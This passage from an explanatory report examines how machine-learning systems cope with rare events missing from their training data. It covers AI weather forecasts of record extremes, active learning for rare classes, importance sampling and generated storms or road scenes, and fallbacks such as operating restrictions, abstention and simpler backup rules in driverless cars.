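A local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole world. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 rainstorm in Dubai, which brought about twice the regional maximum rainfall in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. The researchers who studied these forecasts attribute the success to similar weather in other regions of the training data, and call this transfer "translocation". It resembles the transfer between oceans in the cyclone experiment.

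Tests on local records can therefore show which system gives better warnings of such events, but not whether a model has extrapolated. A model may forecast a local record well because its training data include similar events elsewhere, or poorly because of smoothing or local bias. Withholding every strong storm from training removes those similar events and tests extrapolation directly, but it doesn't measure how well operational models forecast strong storms, because those models are trained on them.

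Familiar patterns can also help a model forecast part of an extreme event correctly. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast. The researchers who studied the event speculate that the models had learned how fast such fronts usually move, which would help them predict the timing but not the unusual temperature contrast.

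Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers on forecasts of extremes and concluded that physics-based models generally still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. Only a few of the papers dealt with such events explicitly, and almost all evaluations on these events used AI models that were trained on squared error and produce a single forecast. The review left out preprints, including the October studies of probabilistic systems. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

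Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. To test for such limits, they suggest removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the models. For heat, this would mean removing comparable heatwaves everywhere, since a network could otherwise learn from those in other regions. Sun and colleagues also propose adding physically simulated storms to the training data (see *Ways to obtain the missing evidence, or to act without it*).

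## Ways to obtain the missing evidence, or to act without it

Developers who know of a gap in their training data can look for real examples of the missing situations, simulate them, build in outside knowledge, or limit what the system does. Only some of these methods provide new evidence about the gap. The others make better use of existing evidence, rely on assumptions, or reduce the harm the gap can cause.

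### Choosing which examples to label

Labelling data often costs more than collecting it. A fleet of cars may record millions of photographs, but people still have to say what each one shows. In pool-based active learning, a developer trains a model on a few labelled examples and uses it to score every unlabelled example in a pool by how useful its label would be. People label the examples with the highest scores, then the developer retrains the model and repeats the process.

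*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), a widely used score that favours examples on which plausible models disagree most. The score is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights, which is the epistemic part of the predictive entropy.

Information about a model's weights may be useless for the predictions people need. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) proves this with a model that predicts outputs for inputs between 0 and 1. As the observations grow in number and lie farther from that range and from one another, their combined BALD score, which measures information about the weights, rises without limit, while the information they give about a prediction inside the range falls to zero. In an experiment, models trained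 on inputs selected by BALD became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew, because larger pools contain more obscure inputs, which BALD tends to score highly.

Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It measures how much a label y at input x would reveal about the label y\* at a target input x\*, averaged over the inputs for which people will use the model:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\,I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\big]$$

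*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) proves that if the developer can add only one label and the model's own probabilities are right, labeling the example with the highest score is expected to reduce the loss on the target inputs the most.

Because EPIG is an average over target inputs, it can give very little weight to rare events. Suppose one label would remove 0.693 nats of uncertainty about flooded roads, which make up one in a million target inputs. That adds only 0.0000007 nats to the label's score, so a label that removes 0.000001 nats of uncertainty about every ordinary road would rank higher. If the developer raises the share of flooded roads among the target inputs to 1%, the contribution rises to 0.007 nats. The target inputs don't need labels, but the developer must have some examples of flooded roads to include.

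### Rare classes and biased starting points

Active learning also needs initial labelled examples, which can bias everything that follows. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested this on social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against religious groups. They started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. They then added labels in batches of 100, chosen either at random or by one of eight active-learning methods, and checked whether the final classifier recognised hatred of seven other groups.

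With least-confidence sampling, which selects comments whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, the classifier found only 2% of the hateful test comments about the other groups. The uncertainty-based methods, including BALD, did worse than random selection on these comments, probably because the first classifier gave unfamiliar kinds of hate speech a low probability of being hateful, so these methods seldom selected them for labeling.

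Discriminative active learning found 55%. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled comments that look least like the labelled ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was not significantly different from the best method's, so a developer who looked only at F1 could have missed the difference in coverage. With every method, more than four in five of the comments that the classifier marked as hateful were false alarms. The bias mattered much less in a set of news articles, where almost every method recovered the missing topic.

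Random sampling would give an unbiased initial sample, but when a class makes up 1% of a collection, 1,000 labels yield only about ten examples of it. Keyword searches take less effort but introduce a bias that is hard to foresee. Silcock and Löwe note that a search for "birth control" returns news coverage heavily skewed towards Catholic perspectives. *FunnelAL* (2026) describes a method for classes as rare as 0.006% of a collection. The method starts from one known example, which may come from outside the collection. At that rarity, finding an example by random labelling would take about 17,000 labels on average.

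A pretrained model can supply some of the missing knowledge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, combined such a model's predictions with those of a smaller model they were training, and report needing less than half as many labels as the best standard method. The benefit depended on what the pretrained model had already learned. On a version of CIFAR-10 with some classes made rare, the pretrained model alone labelled the pool with an average accuracy of 92% across classes. After people had labelled a tenth of the pool, the combined method reached 89%, compared with 41% for the best standard method. On medical images of tissue, the pretrained model alone scored only 16%, and the combined method reached 74%, compared with 72% for the best standard method.

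Active learning is most useful when a pool contains a few rare cases among many common ones. On two of its three image datasets, *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) found significant advantages over random selection mainly when the target class was rare in the pool. Active learning reduces the labeling needed, but not the data collection. If the pool contains no rare cases, no scoring rule can select one, so the developer has to gather data in a different way or place. A few targeted observations can be as useful as millions of random ones (see *When the training data never reach a region*).

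### Making rare events common in a simulator

When real examples are too rare or dangerous to collect, engineers can simulate them. But in an ordinary driving simulation, an event that happens once in a million real trips also happens about once in a million simulated ones. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated trips needed by making the event more common in the simulator and then correcting the results for that change.

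Let p(x) be the normal probability of conditions x, and q(x) the probability that the engineer uses instead. Each run gets a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated probability of a crash is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ crashes}]$$

Suppose the driver ahead brakes very hard in one trip in 10,000, and the simulated car then crashes 10% of the time. The true crash probability is one in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no crash. The engineer instead makes the driver ahead brake hard in half the runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of them crash, the estimate is

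$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00001$$

which is the correct answer. Its standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.3 million runs to be as precise.

The method can fail if the engineer overlooks another way to crash. Suppose the car also hits an animal in one trip in 50,000, without any hard braking ahead. The true crash probability is then three in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that the 1,000 runs include no such collision. The estimate then stays at one in 100,000, and its calculated standard error is still about 14%. If one collision does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 67 times the true value. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but in nearly all of them it is only about a third of the true value.

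*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes this hidden underestimation in a theorem and demonstrates it in an experiment. A sampler that found only one of two routes to failure gave about half the true failure probability, while its error estimate was mostly below 5%. To guard against this, Arief and colleagues train a network to identify the dangerous conditions, and set its threshold cautiously enough that the region it marks should include all of them. They then sample around the most likely conditions in each part of that region. This gives an upper limit on the failure probability, provided that anything more extreme than a dangerous condition is also dangerous.

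The method was tested on a simulated driverless car following a human-driven car for a minute, with the human driver's acceleration varying at random. Checking whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds. Ordinary simulation would have taken an estimated 3.7 months. The driving task only roughly meets the condition that the method's guarantee depends on.

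Importance sampling estimates the probability of a crash in the simulator, which may differ from the probability on the road. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as the engineer assumed, the estimate for crashes caused by hard braking is ten times too low, and more runs will not correct it. Simulation therefore removes the need to wait for rare combinations of known events, but engineers still have to measure how often each event happens on real roads.

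### Heatwaves that occur once in thousands of years

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, applied a related method to week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest. They used PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model fast enough that they could check their results against 50,000 simulated summers. They also trained an AI emulator, a fast imitation of PlaSim, on 100 years of PlaSim's output.

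Their method starts 400 PlaSim runs in early July. At set times, the emulator forecasts how each run will develop. The algorithm copies runs that seem headed for extreme heat and ends some of the others, adjusting the runs' weights to keep the final probabilities correct. The table compares methods by the return periods they could estimate. A heatwave with a return period of 1,000 years has a 0.1% chance of happening in any one year.

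| Method | Simulated summers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PlaSim runs | 400 | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| Sampling guided by the current temperature | 400 | Levels off after about 100 years, as if heatwaves could get no hotter |
| AI emulator alone | 50,000 | Biased even at about 10 years |
| Sampling guided by the emulator's forecasts | 400 | Accurate up to 50,000 years |

For a 10,000-year heatwave, the emulator-guided method was more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation by most measures. For France, the gain in the precision of the estimated probability was smaller, peaking at 25 times and falling to 10 times for the rarest events.

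The emulator could guide accurate estimates despite its own bias because it only decided which runs to continue, while PlaSim's equations produced the heatwaves. A poor forecast wastes computing time, but the weights correct for the choice of runs as long as enough runs follow each route to extreme heat. Sampling by current temperature failed because today's temperature poorly predicts a heatwave next week, so the algorithm ended runs that would have become extreme.

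Lancelin and colleagues leave open how well PlaSim's rare heatwaves match real ones. Their comparison with 50,000 simulated summers shows that the sampling works, but both sets of summers come from the same climate model.

### Generated storms

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026), the model StormGen learned from 268 storms in a ten-year archive to produce hourly maps of rainfall over southeast Texas. StormGen takes the first hours of a real storm and a description, such as the desired duration and peak rainfall, and generates many versions of what might follow.

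Tsao and colleagues ranked storms by how rare their combination of duration and peak intensity was, then checked how many of the most severe 2% of the reference storms had a similar storm in each collection. StormGen's collection matched 45% of them. Hydrologists often extend a short record by moving real storms from elsewhere in the region to the place of interest, but a collection made this way matched only 3%. An equally large collection of observed storms matched 33%, but the confidence intervals overlap, so StormGen was not clearly better than real storms.

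In a harder test, they withheld 96 of the most extreme storm sequences from training, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. They generated 32 continuations of each from its opening rainfall, without giving StormGen the real storm's duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity, and this share was not systematically lower for the most severe storms.

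For Hurricane Harvey, StormGen generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rain near landfall. Their median rainfall over two catchments north of Houston in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. The reference value was within the generated range.

StormGen therefore went beyond its training data, unlike the weather networks trained without strong cyclones. However, those networks had to forecast whether a storm would strengthen, whereas Tsao and colleagues instructed StormGen to generate an extreme storm. Their test shows that StormGen can produce plausible storms beyond its training range, but not that it can predict which ordinary starting conditions will lead to such storms.

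### Why generated storms are not extra years of record

Tsao and colleagues warn that generated storms should count as scenarios, not as years of record. Suppose a ten-year record contains one storm above a certain size. The estimated rate is once in ten years, but the 95% confidence interval is about once in 400 years to once in two years. A generator fitted to this record could produce 1,000 artificial years with 100 such storms. Treating those as real years would narrow the interval to between once in 12 years and once in 8, even though they add no new observations.

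StormGen also tends to produce storms that are too long and too wet, so its output would need calibration before being used to estimate how often floods occur. Scenarios can be useful even without probabilities. When the team scaled 39 real rainfall patterns to the same 24-hour total and ran them through a simplified flood model, the middle 80% of peak flows ranged from about 4,100 to 10,100 cubic metres a second. An engineer who tests a drainage system against only one pattern could miss a dangerous combination of timing and location.

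### Simulated roads

Driverless-car companies also generate scenes that their cars have rarely or never encountered. Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which is a general-purpose model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo adapted it to produce matching camera images and lidar readings, which measure distance with laser light. Waymo says this lets it simulate situations its fleet never directly observed, such as a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

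The simulator can also change how Waymo's car drove in a recorded scene. Waymo says that replaying the recording is not enough for this because the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the car does, so it relies on simulations in which other vehicles respond.

Videos from outside the fleet add new information, such as what a flooded street looks like, but they may reveal little about how deep the water is or when a particular car will start to float. Waymo gives no figures on how closely its simulated scenes match real ones. It published the flooded scene in February 2026, two months before one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio (see *How much data one rare event needs*). The accident shows that being able to generate a scene is not enough to make a car handle it safely, but it doesn't show that the simulation was wrong, because Waymo has not said whether it had used such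 scenes to train or test the car's response.

### Ignorance that moves into the simulator

Information theory sets a limit on what generated data can add. In Young's two-input example, a hidden bit J determines the label at input 1, and all the real data D come from input 0. Suppose a developer fits a generator to D and uses it to produce artificial data S. If the generator has no other source of information about J, then

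$$I(J; S \mid D) = 0$$

The artificial data reveal nothing about J that the real data did not, however many examples the generator produces.

A network trained on S may still become more confident. If the generator labels every example at input 1 with a 1, a million such examples will make the network almost certain that J = 1. It still has a 50% chance of being wrong, but its estimated epistemic uncertainty has fallen nearly to zero. The value of J is now an assumption built into the generator, and the network's uncertainty estimate can't reveal that assumption.

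Generated data can be useful despite this limit. Training rarely extracts everything the real data contain, so generated examples can help a network learn a pattern that was already there. A simulator can also bring information from outside the training data, such as Genie 3's videos or PlaSim's equations. The developer then has to check whether that information is correct for the rare situation.

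Answering this requires evidence that was not used to build the simulator. Withholding extreme storms, as Tsao and colleagues did, provides some. For a flooded road, engineers could drive a real car through a test basin at several known depths and compare its movement with the simulated car's.

### Building in physical laws

A physical law can do the work of data by ruling out most of the relations that would fit the observations. Suppose a car's brakes provide constant friction. Its braking distance is then

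$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. The only unknown is μ, so stops at 50 km/h are enough to estimate it and predict stops at 100 km/h. If μ is 0.5 on a wet road, the car needs about 20 m to stop from 50 km/h and 79 m from 100 km/h. More stops at the lower speed make the prediction at the higher speed more precise.

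The prediction fails if the tyres start to slide on a film of water at high speed. If μ drops to 0.2 at 100 km/h, the car needs 197 m to stop. The laws of motion still hold, but friction is no longer constant. More stops at 50 km/h would never reveal the mistake, and the estimated uncertainty at 100 km/h would keep shrinking around 79 m.

Weather models can mislead in a similar way, because they solve physical equations on a grid that leaves out small features. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for extreme storms with a model that is part physics and part neural network. Starting from the weather before Hurricane Fiona in 2022, they used an optimisation method to find small changes that made the simulated storm turn west and hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm reached a pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy.

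The grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Without any changes, the model gave Fiona a central pressure of 976 to 990 hPa, while the real storm's was about 930 to 935 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal call this a major weakness and say they do not know its effect. When they ran their altered storm on a finer grid, its lowest pressure was 929 hPa, so it was still stronger than Sandy.

Their search also doesn't measure how likely the storm is. None of 1,000 simulations with random changes of similar size came close to it. As an outside check, they compared the cold air that helped the storm grow with more than 60 years of weather-balloon measurements over Virginia, and found that it was near the limit of the records for that time of year. Without a probability, an insurer could not use such a storm to set a price, though emergency planners could use it to test their plans.

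### Restricting where a system operates

If developers can't get data for some situations, they can keep the system out of them. A driverless taxi company can avoid snow, freeways or roads that flood, and a hospital can limit a model to the age groups in its training data. These restrictions work even if the model's uncertainty estimates are poor, because people set them in advance.

Restrictions deny service to people who need the system in the excluded situations. They also leave the gap in the data, since a fleet that never drives in snow collects no data about snow. To lift the restriction safely, the company needs another source of evidence, such as test drives with a human at the wheel.

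A restriction also protects only against gaps that someone has noticed. If it applies only under certain conditions, it needs a reliable signal of those conditions, which Waymo did not get from weather alerts in the Atlanta flood. A wider restriction, such as suspending service whenever it rains, would depend less on forecasts but prevent many more trips.

### Abstaining

A system can also decline to answer or hand the case to a person. This keeps it in use for ordinary cases, but it has to recognise the unusual ones (see *Whether a model's uncertainty estimate reveals the gap*). If a handover counts as a loss of 1 and a mistake as a loss of 100, the system should hand over any case where its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. A model that estimates this chance at 0.1% when it is really 50% will answer the case itself, with an expected loss of 50 instead of 1.

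When cases in the gap are rare, abstention can cause many unnecessary handovers for each mistake it prevents. Suppose one case in 10,000 falls in the gap, where the model is wrong half the time. A detector flags 80% of these cases and 2% of the ordinary ones, which the model would have got right. If a person takes over every flagged case and never errs, 10,000 cases produce about 201 handovers and 0.4 fewer mistakes on average. This is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than about 500 times as bad as a handover. If the detector flags only 8% of the cases in the gap, a mistake must be more than about 5,000 times as bad.

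Handovers also need someone available to take them. If all the vehicles in a fleet have the same gap, one event can produce many requests at once, as San Francisco's power cut did for Waymo. Planning for the average number of handovers is therefore not enough.

### Falling back to a simpler rule

A simpler rule, such as slowing down or stopping, can also replace the model's decision. Waymo describes a separate onboard system that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, this separate system acts as "a hard backstop".

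The check only has to detect that the proposed path is dangerous, not that the situation is unfamiliar, so it can catch some mistakes the main system makes with full confidence. But it covers only the dangers that its designers included or that its own AI has learned to recognise. Driving into floodwater may not break a traffic law or involve a collision, so the check would also need a limit on water depth and a way to measure it.

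The simpler rule can be harmful too. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but not in a fast lane or in rising water. A rule that overrides the model too readily will also cause delays and hard braking in situations the model would have handled well.

Some cautious rules always apply, so they need no trigger. With constant friction, a car that always drives 20% slower needs 36% less distance to brake. This helps with hazards that neither the developer nor the model predicted, but it makes every trip slower.
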